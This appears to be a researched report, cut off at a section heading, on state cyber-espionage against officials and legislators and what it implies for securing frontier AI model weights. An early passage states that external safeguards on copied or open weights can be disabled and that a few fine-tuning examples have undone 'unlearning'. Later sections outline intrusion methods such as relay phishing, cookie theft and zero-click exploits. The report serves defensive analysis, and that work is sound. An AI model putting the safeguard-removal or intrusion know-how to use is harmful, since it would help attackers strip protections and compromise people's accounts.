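# State cyber-espionage against officials and the security of frontier AI model weights

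## What model weights are and how state espionage works

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training and uses to produce its output. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. A few companies hold the weights of the most capable models and keep them private. State cyber-espionage is the theft of information from computers and phones by a government or people working for one. The United States, several allies and private security firms accuse Chinese and Russian intelligence services of breaking into the networks, accounts and phones of officials and legislators. These services also have reason to want model weights, and AI developers and governments now have to judge how much can be learned about the danger to the weights from past attacks on officials.

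### Why a copy is enough

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, is a web of simple connected units, and a weight is the strength of one connection. During training, software feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights a little each time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the parameters that "allow AI models to process inputs and generate outputs". After training, the developer has the weights as a set of files. RAND, an American research organisation, estimates in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that these files take up terabytes for a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The study also supplied the grades of attacker and of protection that policy discussions now use.

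Nearly all the expense comes before those files exist. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now several generations old. The developer also had to gather the training data and work out improvements to the training method. Someone who copies the finished weights skips all of this. According to RAND, a thief would still need the architecture, which is the layout into which the numbers fit, and computing power to run the model, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). An engineer could leave the building with the architecture memorized, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights. The half-cent figure is a price per use and assumes that the thief already has suitable machines, which a state can be expected to have or be able to rent.

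Many of a developer's safeguards run on its own servers and are not part of the weights. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can filter questions and answers, check who its customers are and watch for abuse, but none of these measures come with a copy of the weights. The developer also trains the model to refuse certain requests. That training changes the weights, so a copy includes it, but whoever holds the copy can undo it with further training, called fine-tuning.

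The evidence for this comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that external safeguards on such models, such as content filters, can be "trivially disabled". Safeguards inside the weights hold up somewhat better, though not well. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated state-of-the-art methods for making models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. The best counter-example is removing harmful material from the training data. Every copy of the weights then has the same gap in its knowledge, and Bengio and colleagues report that this can resist hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. It may also remove some useful abilities, which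 gives developers a reason to limit it.

Someone who steals a closed model might lack the software that runs it, which publishers of open models usually supply. But closed models are on average more capable than open ones, and the developer may have relied on external safeguards because it never meant to release the weights. Bengio and colleagues conclude that stolen weights would carry risks like those of open ones, "but potentially without any of the mitigations". The developer can correct a fault in the model on its own servers for every customer at once, but it has no way to correct a stolen copy on someone else's machine.

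### Espionage, sabotage and crime

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into a computer system or device without permission, for example to steal or destroy information. Cyber-espionage is the use of such attacks to steal information for a state. Copying data out of a network without permission is called exfiltration, and spies want to do it without the owner noticing. Sabotage aims to damage or disrupt. BusinessWorld's *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say* reports that US intelligence agencies consider China capable of sabotage as well, since their annual threat assessment held that Beijing could compromise American infrastructure through cyberattacks.

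Many criminals make money with ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and they have to reveal themselves to collect. State spies try to stay hidden, sometimes for a very long time. In August 2025, CISA (2025), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, published a warning about Chinese state hackers with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and foreign partners. It described the hackers' aim as "persistent, long-term access to networks". Stealth works particularly well for stealing weights because the thief copies the files and leaves the originals in place.

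The three categories overlap. An intruder who can read a system can often damage it too, so access gained for spying may later be used for sabotage. Some people who spy for states also do it for profit.

### The services and their contractors

The cases most often involve China's main civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security (MSS), and its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which runs its own operations. The US Justice Department's *Seven Hackers Associated with Chinese Government Charged with Computer Intrusions* lists the aims of one group working for the MSS as repression of critics abroad, economic espionage and foreign intelligence. Spying on an AI company would fall under economic espionage. China's national police, the Ministry of Public Security, appears mostly in cases where the targets are dissidents. The most relevant Russian service is the SVR,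 the Foreign Intelligence Service. Security firms track hackers widely believed to belong to it as APT29, Midnight Blizzard or Cozy Bear. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a skilled group that stays in its victims' systems.

China gives much of its hacking work to private companies. The fullest account of this business comes from charges that the US Justice Department (2025) unsealed in March 2025 against twelve people, including eight employees of a company called i-Soon and two police officers. Prosecutors allege that i-Soon charged the two ministries between roughly $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and that it sold or tried to sell stolen data to at least 43 of their bureaus. Sometimes a ministry ordered a particular target, and sometimes the company broke in on its own initiative and looked for a buyer afterwards. It also trained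 police staff to hack. Prosecutors say other contractors searched widely for vulnerable computers and sold to third parties what the government did not want.

If that account is right, the prospect of a buyer would be enough for a contractor to try to steal a model's weights, even without an order from Beijing. But a business that searches widely for vulnerable computers mostly finds badly defended ones, so its success at breaking into mailboxes is weak evidence of how it would fare against a well-guarded target.

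Other firms sell to the services more directly. The NSA named three Chinese companies in connection with the August 2025 warning and said they supply cyber products and services to the MSS and the PLA. The US Treasury had already sanctioned one of them that January, as Decipher's *US Gov Links Private Chinese Firms to Salt Typhoon Hacks* (2025) noted. Russian hackers seem to buy from outside suppliers too. In November 2026 the French security firm Sekoia described a campaign against phones that it attributed to APT29. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *APT29 Watering Holes Target Unpatched iPhones and Android Devices*, Sekoia thinks the group got its attack code from a third party and suspects that a commercial spyware vendor developed part of it.

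### How intruders get in

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in software or hardware that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code that uses it. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker has not yet fixed, often because the maker does not know about it. Once a fix exists, the flaw is called patched (security firms also say "n-day"), but attackers can still use it against any device where the fix has not been installed.

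State hackers often succeed by using flaws that have already been patched. In their August 2025 warning, quoted by Information Security Buzz, the agencies wrote that the Chinese groups were having "considerable success" with publicly known flaws and that investigators had seen no zero-days in that activity. The Android attack that Sekoia described also used patched flaws, one in the Chrome browser, which Google had fixed in March 2026, and one in a graphics driver, for which a fix had shipped in August 2025. The attackers' widest push came in the last days of August 2026, according to Mediasat's *Hackers hijacked Ukraine’s Plerdy tracker to target phones* (2026), so the Chrome fix was about five months old by then. The services may still have zero-days, but a zero-day loses much of its value once a defender discovers it, so they have little reason to risk one where an old flaw will do.

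In phishing, an attacker uses a deceptive message or website to trick a person into handing over a password. Many services therefore also ask for a one-time code, but attackers can get around this with relay phishing. A fake sign-in page passes the victim's password and code to the real site as the victim types them, and the attacker keeps the resulting logged-in session.

A session is the period during which a site treats a user as signed in. The site places a small piece of data, a cookie, in the user's browser and then accepts it in place of the password. ETV Bharat's *Russian-Linked Hackers Used Chrome And Qualcomm Flaws To Target Android Phones* (2026) explains that an attacker who copies the cookie may be able to enter the account without the password. Phishing-resistant sign-in stops relay phishing because it uses a hardware key or a passkey tied to the real site, so a fake page receives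 nothing usable. It does much less against malicious software that copies the cookie from the victim's phone after a genuine sign-in, which is the approach the attackers in Sekoia's report took.

How much an intruder gains depends on whose account they take over. An ordinary employee's account may open one mailbox, while an administrator's may open all of them. Privileged access means rights on a system, or knowledge of it, that let a person reach its most sensitive contents. At an AI developer, the people with privileged access include those who can read the weight files and those who can change the systems that guard them. An outsider can try to take over their accounts. Security staff use the term "insider threat" for the risk that people with such access will themselves commit theft or sabotage, whether by choice, for pay or under pressure. RAND observed that most uses of a model do not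 require free access to the full weights, so a developer can limit the size of this group to some extent.

### Who says who did it

Attribution is the judgement that a particular group or state was responsible for an operation. Almost every claim about state espionage depends on such a judgement, and the supporting evidence varies a great deal.

Governments can draw on investigations in several countries and on legal powers that private firms lack. US prosecutors cite fairly concrete evidence tying a Chinese hacker, Yin Kecheng, to the break-in at the Treasury in late 2024. They say the intrusion used servers rented through an account that he and his associates had set up, and that this account and others linked to it paid for servers used in further attacks. Leaked documents posted online in 2024 also exposed i-Soon's efforts to break into foreign governments' systems at Beijing's direction,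 according to Nextgov's *US charges 12 Chinese nationals for hacks into government systems* (2025). Still, the defendants were at large when prosecutors announced the charges. The Justice Department itself describes the contents of the indictments as "merely allegations", and no court will test them unless someone stands trial.

Security firms usually identify hackers from technical traces, and the careful ones state how confident they are. Sekoia linked the phone campaign to APT29 with "moderate to high confidence" because one of the compromised websites still had traces of a 2025 APT29 operation, and because Google analysts saw similarities to an attack by the group in 2024. Similar methods are weaker evidence when hackers buy from outside suppliers, as Sekoia believes these did, because a supplier can have several customers. The Free Press Journal's *Russia-Linked Hackers Used Compromised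 Websites To Steal Data From Unpatched iPhones* reports that nobody has independently confirmed the finding.

An attribution made with high confidence is not always better supported than a more cautious one. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, and it attributed the campaign to the Chinese state "with high confidence". Homeland Security News Wire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025) pointed out that the company had not revealed how it reached that conclusion. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the attribution "unfounded speculation", according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. China gave much the same answer to the charges of March 2025. It would presumably deny a true accusation as readily as a false one, so its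 denials are a weaker reason for doubt than the missing evidence.

Each security firm names the activity it can see, so the hackers in the August 2025 warning appear in industry reports as Salt Typhoon, Operator Panda and RedMike, among other names. The NSA wrote only that the activity "partially overlaps" with what the industry reports under such names. Two reports about "Salt Typhoon" may therefore not concern exactly the same people.

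Claims from unnamed sources need the most caution because readers cannot check them, though they may well be true. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times cited two unidentified people in December 2026 on how well OpenAI and Anthropic protect their models, and Reuters could not verify the account.

### From mailboxes to model weights

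One reason to apply the record on officials to AI developers is motive. The American threat assessment that BusinessWorld reported also stated that Beijing wants to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030, and prosecutors say that Yin and an associate sought to profit from hacking American technology companies, among many other victims. Some of the methods used against officials also apply. People who work at AI companies have phones, email accounts and open sessions, as officials do, and can be just as slow to install updates.

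Mailboxes and model weights are very different targets. A mailbox is meant to be accessible to its owner from anywhere, and a spy who copies only half of it still has something to read, whereas half a set of weights is of little use. The full set runs to terabytes, and RAND expected that size to make copying easier to notice or prevent. However, a company that sells access to its model cannot simply disconnect the weights, because it has to keep them on machines that answer requests from the internet. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights. The attacks on officials are good evidence that a determined intelligence service can get into an employee's account or phone, but they do not show whether it could get from there to the weight files and move them out unnoticed.

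## Break-ins at agencies, legislatures and their communications providers

Spies can obtain an official's calls or emails without breaking into the official's own devices. In several of the best-known recent cases, they broke into a telephone company, an email provider or an office network and took its users' messages. The people affected could have done little to prevent this, however careful they were with their own phones and passwords.

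### The telephone companies

Salt Typhoon is the usual name for the hackers who got into American telephone networks. Newspapers revealed the intrusions in the autumn of 2024, and the FBI and CISA confirmed them in a joint statement that November. The hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about wiretaps ordered by US courts. CNA's *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon* reports that US officials allege the hackers targeted nine companies, including Verizon, AT&T, T-Mobile and Lumen, and took audio of calls as well as many call records.

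Call records show who called whom and when, and for mobile phones can show roughly where, but they don't contain what was said. Anne Neuberger, then the White House's deputy national security adviser for cyber matters, said in December 2024 that the hackers had gathered data on many people around Washington to identify the phones' owners and find officials worth spying on. She thought the hackers had probably then intercepted the calls or texts of fewer than 100 people. Newspapers citing unnamed sources reported that the targets included phones used by Donald Trump and JD Vance, who were then running for office. The FBI did not publish any names.

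The hackers mostly got in through publicly known flaws in routers, the machines that direct traffic between networks. In an August 2025 warning, the American agencies and their foreign partners dated the activity to at least 2021. Some of the intruders may therefore have had access for years, though the warning does not give a duration for each company. Neuberger also described one company where the hackers gained access to much of the network by taking over a single administrator's account that could reach more than 100,000 routers.

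Investigators discovered the campaign partly by luck. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, wrote in January 2025 that her staff had earlier found the same hackers in federal networks without knowing about the wider campaign, and that this helped investigators gain access to servers the hackers had rented. The attribution to China is better supported than most. Agencies from twelve other countries signed the August 2025 warning, and the US Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company, Sichuan Juxinhe, for direct involvement. But much of the evidence is secret, no court has examined it, and Beijing denies responsibility.

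*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) and CNA both describe a report on American phone networks that CISA commissioned and received in June 2022. The report called the situation "perilous" and warned that attackers anywhere in the world could compromise the networks, and that connections with foreign carriers could give them trusted access. CISA kept the report from the public for four years, until a lawsuit forced its release. Senator Ron Wyden argues that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards on phone companies before the hack. That is plausible, since the hackers relied on known flaws that such standards could have required companies to fix, but Congress might not have acted.

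In August 2026, a House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned telecom firms had kept equipment, data centre space and network connections in the United States despite federal crackdowns (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). One of their networks appeared in routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used. This is weak evidence that the firm took part in the hacking, because internet traffic crosses many networks whose owners don't know its purpose.

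The stolen wiretap information can show a spy service which of its agents the FBI is watching. A later intrusion may have exposed similar information. In March 2026 the FBI notified Congress that hackers had penetrated networks holding information related to people under FBI investigation, according to CNA's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate*. The attribution to China rests on later press reports, and the public account does not establish how the hackers got in or how long they stayed.

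### Two attacks through Microsoft

Much of the US government's email runs on Microsoft's servers. In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations without stealing any passwords. The victims included Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary; Nicholas Burns, then ambassador to China; and Congressman Don Bacon. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts set up by the US government to study serious incidents.

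After a user signs in, an online service issues a token that stands in for the password. Microsoft digitally signs each token with a secret key, and its servers accept any token with a valid signature. Storm-0558 had obtained one of these keys, so it could forge tokens for other people's accounts. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft should have retired it years earlier. It was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's systems let tokens signed with it open government and company mailboxes too. Strong passwords and hardware security keys gave no protection because the forged tokens bypassed the sign-in.

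The hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The State Department's security staff detected the intrusion, which Microsoft had missed, on 15 June 2023 because they paid for more detailed logs than many customers had and had written an alert for unusual access to mail. They told Microsoft the next day. The board judged that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a series of errors by Microsoft. It also found that Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

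The board assessed that Storm-0558 was affiliated with China and pursuing espionage. Google had told the board that the group was linked to Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign in which hackers broke into Google and dozens of other companies. If that link is right, the group that read an ambassador's email in 2023 was already attacking technology firms well over a decade earlier.

The Russian group Midnight Blizzard broke into Microsoft a few months later. By Microsoft's account, the attack began in late November 2023 with password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. One password worked on an old test account that did not require a second sign-in step. From there the hackers found a forgotten test application with extensive rights in Microsoft's corporate email system, and they used it to read the mail of senior executives and of staff in the security and legal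 departments. Microsoft detected them on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks later.

At first the hackers seemed to want to know what Microsoft knew about them. In March 2024, Microsoft said the hackers were using information from the stolen emails to try to gain more access, and had reached some of its source code and internal systems. The emails included passwords and other access details that customers had sent to Microsoft. Some were correspondence with federal agencies, so in April CISA issued an emergency directive ordering the affected agencies to replace any exposed credentials.

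The attribution to Russia's SVR is firm by the standards of the field, since Microsoft made it with confidence after investigating its own network and the US government adopted it. For an AI developer, how the hackers got in matters at least as much as who they were. They started with a neglected test account and ended up with source code, even though Microsoft has some of the world's best-resourced security teams.

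### Parliaments and their staff

The evidence is much weaker for the most recent intrusion at the US Congress. On 7 January 2026 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Salt Typhoon had accessed email systems used by staff of the House committees on China, foreign affairs, intelligence and the armed services. The intrusions were detected in December 2025, according to ARY News' *China hacked email systems of US congressional committee staffers, FT reports* (2026). One source said it was unclear whether the hackers had reached lawmakers' emails. Reuters could not verify the report, and a Chinese embassy spokesman condemned "unfounded speculation and accusations".

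Nextgov's own two sources were more guarded. Its report, reproduced in Briefly's *Chinese hackers targeted email systems of US congressional staff, people familiar say*, says Chinese hackers targeted the inboxes of staff on several committees, but they may not have gotten into them. The sources would not name the committees because the investigation was at an early stage, and Nextgov could not confirm that Salt Typhoon was responsible. Nusca (2026), in *‘Salt Typhoon’ hackers accessed email of U.S. congressional committee staff*, noted that nobody had yet established whether the hackers saw the contents of the emails.

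Some kind of operation against House staff seems likely, because two news organisations had sources for it and CNA still described a "compromise" of certain committee networks in August 2026. The link to Salt Typhoon is less certain. No public account explains how the hackers got in, how long they had access or what they took.

Hackers have also targeted the offices that do research for Congress. In November 2025 the Senate's Sergeant at Arms warned several offices that hackers might have accessed their communications with the Congressional Budget Office, which gives lawmakers financial analysis, ARY News reported. In late 2024 a foreign adversary had read emails between congressional staff and the Congressional Research Service, according to the Nextgov report. The questions staff ask researchers can reveal what legislation they are planning well before they publish a draft.

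Hackers broke into the network of the German parliament, the Bundestag, in April and May 2015, in one of Europe's best-documented cases. German press accounts trace the break-in to emails made to look as if they came from the United Nations. The hackers then obtained administrators' rights and could move through the network at will. An outside security company reportedly noticed parliamentary computers contacting a suspicious server, and Germany's domestic intelligence service passed on the warning. The amount of data stolen is commonly put at about 16 gigabytes, and the breach affected the email accounts of several members and of Chancellor Angela Merkel. Parliament later had to switch off its network for several days to rebuild it. Sixteen gigabytes is less than a fiftieth of a terabyte, so even this broad theft was far smaller than the files of a frontier model.

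German prosecutors obtained an arrest warrant in 2020 for Dmitry Badin, an alleged officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The European Union then imposed sanctions on him, the head of the GRU and the unit it held responsible, more than five years after the attack. Badin has not stood trial for it.

### A contractor with its own network of hijacked devices

On 26 August 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. They belonged to QTFY, a group that worked for the Chinese company Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology. The case shows the equipment behind Chinese espionage unusually clearly, but some headlines about it were badly misleading.

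QScan searched the internet for weaknesses and automatically infected poorly protected devices such as home routers and security cameras. It had more than 200 exploits, and on one day in 2024 it worked through over two million scanning and attack tasks, according to an FBI agent's affidavit that Kapko (2026) quoted in *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*. The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve, DOJ* reports that the group exploited devices in more than 130 countries.

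The infected devices then became part of QTRouter, which hid where attacks came from. An operator in China could send traffic through a chain of hijacked devices and rented servers, ending with a device near the victim. The victim's security staff would then see what looked like a connection from a local person at home. They could not stop such traffic by blocking foreign addresses, and they would risk shutting out real users if they blocked every suspicious local address.

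*China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory from the FBI, the NSA and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force (CNMF), adds that the group kept a database from nearly a decade of scanning. When someone discovered a new flaw, the hackers could look up who was running the affected product instead of starting a search. This leaves defenders less time to install a fix, perhaps very little.

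The Justice Department's first press release listed the Senate, NASA, the Federal Reserve and several other agencies as victims. Two days later, the department changed the wording to describe them only as "among the targets", explaining that it wanted the release to match the affidavit (The Next Web, *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later*). By then, news outlets had already run headlines saying that the hackers broke into all of them. The affidavit and the advisory support a much more mixed set of outcomes.

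| Target | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | May 2018 | Scanning; attempt to get in failed |
| NASA | August 2019 | Attempt failed |
| Justice Department and Federal Reserve | August 2019 | Hackers used an exploit; the advisory gives no result |
| More than 300 organisations worldwide | May 2024 | Hackers stole data |
| Three Energy Department laboratories, the National Institutes of Health, another health agency and a maker of security devices | September 2024 | Intrusions through zero-days |
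| US Senate | March 2026 | Scanning; attempt to get in failed |
| A US election system | June 2026 | Scanning; attempt to get in failed |

The attempt on NASA failed because NASA had already patched the flaw the hackers tried to use, which was in the software staff use to connect from outside, as Avcioglu (2026) reported from the affidavit. In September 2024, the hackers used three zero-days, flaws with no patch available, against the laboratories. The flaws were in a product from Ivanti, an American software company, that its customers run at the edge of their networks. The public documents do not show what the hackers took or how long they stayed.

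The May 2024 thefts also began with a flaw in a security product, this one made by Check Point. The victims included defence contractors, financial institutions and universities. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Lumen, the telecom company whose researchers helped the FBI, as saying the group was particularly fond of research communities because advanced science is so collaborative. The advisory also lists a failed attempt on an American semiconductor company in February 2024. QTFY was clearly interested in advanced technology, although none of the published targets is an AI developer.

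The affidavit states that Nanjing Xinjiuwei received payments from the MSS, and the Justice Department says the PLA was also a client. The Record reports that the FBI knew of unspecified customers outside the Chinese government. According to the FBI, NSA and CNMF, the company employed former PLA members, and its hackers bought and sold exploits and access to victims' networks on a freelance market. One MSS unit it dealt with also had a relationship with a company associated with Salt Typhoon, and another had given contracts to i-Soon in 2019. Lumen calls the company a "quartermaster", after the officer who supplies an army, because different groups of spies could share its equipment.

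Such sharing makes attribution harder, since tracing an attack to QTRouter does not identify the customer who carried it out. The evidence linking the platforms to China is much stronger. Investigators traced addresses used in the NASA attempt to places and email accounts in China, and technical traces showed Chinese government staff using QTRouter from four areas of the country. The Chinese embassy said it was unfamiliar with the specifics and accused Washington of using cybersecurity to smear China. A judge authorised the seizure that the sworn affidavit supported, but no trial has tested the allegations.

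The effect of the seizure may not last. Both platforms stopped working because they depended on three internet domains that the FBI took over. But the group had already moved QScan to a new domain in December 2025, and it can presumably build versions of both tools that use other domains.

### Suppliers, delay and bulk collection

Suppliers attract spies because one break-in can expose many customers. Storm-0558 reached 22 organisations with one Microsoft key, and the hackers in the telephone networks could search millions of people's records for the few they wanted. In the Ivanti and Check Point cases, the hackers attacked each customer separately, but they used a weakness in a product the customers had bought. AI developers also use telephone companies, email providers and security products, so even if a developer protects its model weights very well, spies could still obtain messages that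 describe how the protection works.

How long intruders stay hidden varies greatly. The two attacks on Microsoft's systems lasted about six or seven weeks before someone noticed, while the telephone intrusions may have gone on for years. Lawfare notes that one network of hijacked devices used by Chinese hackers ran for two years before its discovery, and that another, formed in May 2020, survived until September 2024. QTFY had been active since 2018, but Kapko reports that the FBI had been investigating it since at least 2019, so it was under investigation for most of that time. All these figures come from operations that someone eventually found. Undiscovered operations could have lasted longer, so the known cases may overstate how quickly defenders detect intruders.

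Hackers collected data first and chose their targets later most clearly in the telephone networks, where they needed call records to work out whom to listen to. QTFY did much the same with computers when it stored years of scans for later use. Bulk collection is common but far from universal; Storm-0558, for example, could go straight to the mailboxes it wanted. When spies do collect in bulk, the people whose data they take need not be important yet. A foreign service could hold an engineer's call records for years and find them useful only when the engineer joins an AI company and gains access to its weights.

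## Attacks on officials and advisers as individuals

Spies can also target a person directly by attacking their phone or mailbox, posing as someone they trust, or offering money. The target's actions matter more in these cases than in the break-ins at telephone companies and Microsoft. Phones with current software were safe from a Russian campaign in 2026, and two Americans escaped other approaches because they grew suspicious and talked to someone. But the targets of one email attack had almost no chance of avoiding it, because viewing the message was enough for the attack to work.

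### Phones attacked through ordinary websites

The phone campaign that Sekoia linked to APT29 in November 2026 used watering-hole attacks, in which hackers put malicious code on websites they expect their targets to visit. Sekoia first found the code on the website of a Ukrainian gas producer. It later found more on the sites of an American chemical industry association, a Czech far-right movement and a Bulgarian military-themed outlet, among others.

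The attackers also built copies of two websites, which displayed the genuine sites' content with the malicious code added to every page. One was the site of America250, which marks the 250th anniversary of US independence. Sekoia's researchers suggested that the hackers could have used invitations to anniversary events to send people to the copy. The other was the site of Raffles London at The OWO, an expensive hotel near Downing Street and the Ministry of Defence.

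The attackers got their widest reach through Plerdy, a Ukrainian company whose tracking script measures visitors on thousands of websites. From 27 August to 3 September 2026, they delivered their own code through the script. Infosecurity Magazine reports that this exposed people visiting hundreds of sites. According to Mediasat, the sites using the tracker included some tied to the Ukrainian army, its special forces, military recruitment and drone makers.

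Whichever site a person visited, the code first identified the phone's operating system and browser version. The attackers' server then sent an exploit that fitted, and the owner did not have to tap or download anything. The losses depended on the phone:

| Phone and software | What the attackers could take |
|---|---|
| iPhones with iOS 16.7 and some neighbouring versions | Cookies |
| iPhones with iOS 18.5 | Text messages, email, WhatsApp and Telegram data, passwords, contacts, call history, location, photos and stored files |
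| Android phones with a Qualcomm graphics chip and certain older versions of Chrome | Cookies, saved logins, browsing history and Wi-Fi passwords |

Even the shorter lists are serious, because a stolen cookie can open a webmail account. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers target iOS and Android users with n-day exploits* adds that none of the malware stayed on the phone after sending out the data. The attackers therefore had to infect the phone again to follow later conversations, but the owner presumably had less chance of noticing. Sekoia did not establish how many phones the hackers compromised (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian state-linked hackers target iPhone, Android devices in zero-click espionage campaign*).

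Apple, Google and Qualcomm had fixed every flaw before the campaign began, and Sekoia stressed that the attacks did not work on phones with current software. But updates do not stop every attack. In September 2026 Google disclosed one on its Pixel phones that used a previously unknown flaw.

Sekoia has "moderate to high confidence" that APT29 or a subgroup of it was responsible. Google had analysed similar attacks carried out through Mongolian government websites in 2023 and 2024. Lecigne, writing for Google in *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits*, linked those attacks to APT29 with only "moderate confidence", so the resemblance cannot make Sekoia's attribution much firmer than Google's. The traces of APT29's 2025 operation are better evidence because they don't depend on Google's judgement. The concentration on Ukraine would fit any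 of several Russian services.

### Spyware that governments can buy

Part of the attack code, a toolkit called DarkSword, is suspected to have a commercial origin. The hackers used it against iPhones running iOS 18.5. Other hackers had already used it against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Malaysia. Sekoia expects such sharing to become more common because attacks cost less and take less skill with a finished toolkit.

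The best-known commercial spyware is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, which says it sells only to governments. In May 2022 the Spanish government announced that Pegasus had infected the phones of the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, and the defence minister, Margarita Robles, in 2021. It did not say who was responsible.

Otto (2026), in *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom*, reports a case from Serbia in October 2026. The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, examined the phone of Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade, then passed it to the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. The Citizen Lab found "with high confidence" that Pegasus spyware had infected the phone in 2026. The attack was zero-click, meaning that Đokić did not have to open or tap anything.

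The evidence about Serbian officials is less complete. Apple warned Rade Bajić, a lawyer in the prosecutor's office for organised crime, that he was a target, but neither group of researchers could identify the spyware. Bajić attributes the targeting to his work on a corruption case against government officials. In September the SHARE Foundation had described a wave of attacks on 14 people, including a member of parliament and a local official. Otto describes them as targets, whereas the rector's phone was confirmed to be infected. Finding Pegasus on a phone identifies the spyware but not the customer who used it, so it does not prove that the Serbian government was behind the attack, however obvious its motive.

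*Threat landscape about mobile devices*, by the French government's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, confirms that the problem reaches well beyond Serbia. The agency had handled several cases of spyware on individuals' phones over three years. It notes that some zero-click attacks use a chain of zero-days, and prompt updates cannot stop those. A state that buys such spyware does not need its own experts to find the flaws. An AI company concerned about its engineers' phones therefore has to consider more governments than the few with the strongest hacking services.

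### Email that attacks when someone looks at it

In July 2026, agencies from sixteen countries warned of a Russian state-supported group that Dutch intelligence had named Laundry Bear. According to their joint advisory, *Russian State-Supported Cyber Actors Conduct Phishing Campaign Targeting Users of Zimbra Collaboration* (FBI Internet Crime Complaint Center, 2026), the group had been breaking into mailboxes since at least July 2025 through a flaw in Zimbra, an email system that organisations can run themselves.

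Webmail software should remove any program hidden in a message before displaying it. Zimbra's software did not remove the code in Laundry Bear's emails, so the code ran inside the reader's signed-in session with the reader's access to the mailbox. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Russian hackers can steal government emails without victims clicking a link* that even previewing the message was enough. The reader did not have to click a link, open an attachment or type a password.

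The code tried to copy the last 90 days of email, the organisation's address directory, the password saved in the browser and the backup codes for two-factor sign-in. It also tried to create an extra password, of the type Zimbra offers for mail programs that cannot handle two-factor sign-in, which would let the hackers return later without a code. The Hacker News' *Russian Espionage Group Exploited Zimbra Zero-Day to Steal Mail and 2FA Codes* (2026) points out that installing the fix does not cancel anything already stolen, so administrators also have to revoke old passwords and check for newly created ones.

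Training staff to distrust links and strange senders, the usual advice, could do little against these emails. They needed no link, and from November 2025 the group sent some of them from real accounts it had taken over. Administrators had no fix to install until Zimbra released one on 6 November 2025.

DiMolfetta reports that more than ten Western organisations were compromised. The affected sectors include government, defence, energy, police, media and technology. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, also listed sectors, but The Hacker News cautions that this list shows whom the hackers targeted, not whom they successfully attacked. The Record's *International alert spotlights Russia-linked attacks on Zimbra webmail* quotes Proofpoint, another security firm, as saying that the group compromised "government, high science, and defense industrial base targets"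 in the United States.

The sources also disagree about dates. Proofpoint says the group used the flaw for at least five months before the fix, while the agencies' starting date of July 2025 implies about four. In July 2026 the agencies called the campaign ongoing, but SC Media's *Russian hackers exploited Zimbra zero-day in espionage campaigns* (2026) reports that it stopped in February, after researchers had published the group's methods. The agencies' account is probably more reliable, because they can draw on information from victims in many countries, while SC Media was summarising another outlet's account of Proofpoint's findings. Proofpoint may also have merely stopped seeing the attacks.

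Laundry Bear's skills seem uneven. Before this campaign, it had guessed common passwords and bought stolen ones from criminals. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers exploit unpatched Zimbra servers to steal emails* (2026) reports that Dutch intelligence first identified the group while investigating a breach at the national police, where the group had used stolen session cookies to enter employees' accounts. The agencies saw signs that AI had helped write the simple program that received the stolen mail, and they thought the group probably lacked advanced technical knowledge. The group still used a zero-day for months, so having one is weak evidence that a group is among the most capable attackers.

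The agencies concluded that the group "almost certainly" had Russian government backing because it worked covertly, stayed for a long time and never demanded money. They did not name a service. Another security firm, Seqrite, had attributed with medium confidence a similar attack on a Ukrainian agency to Fancy Bear, a group usually linked to Russian military intelligence. Dutch intelligence considers the two groups separate, although their methods overlap.

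### Impersonation and relay phishing

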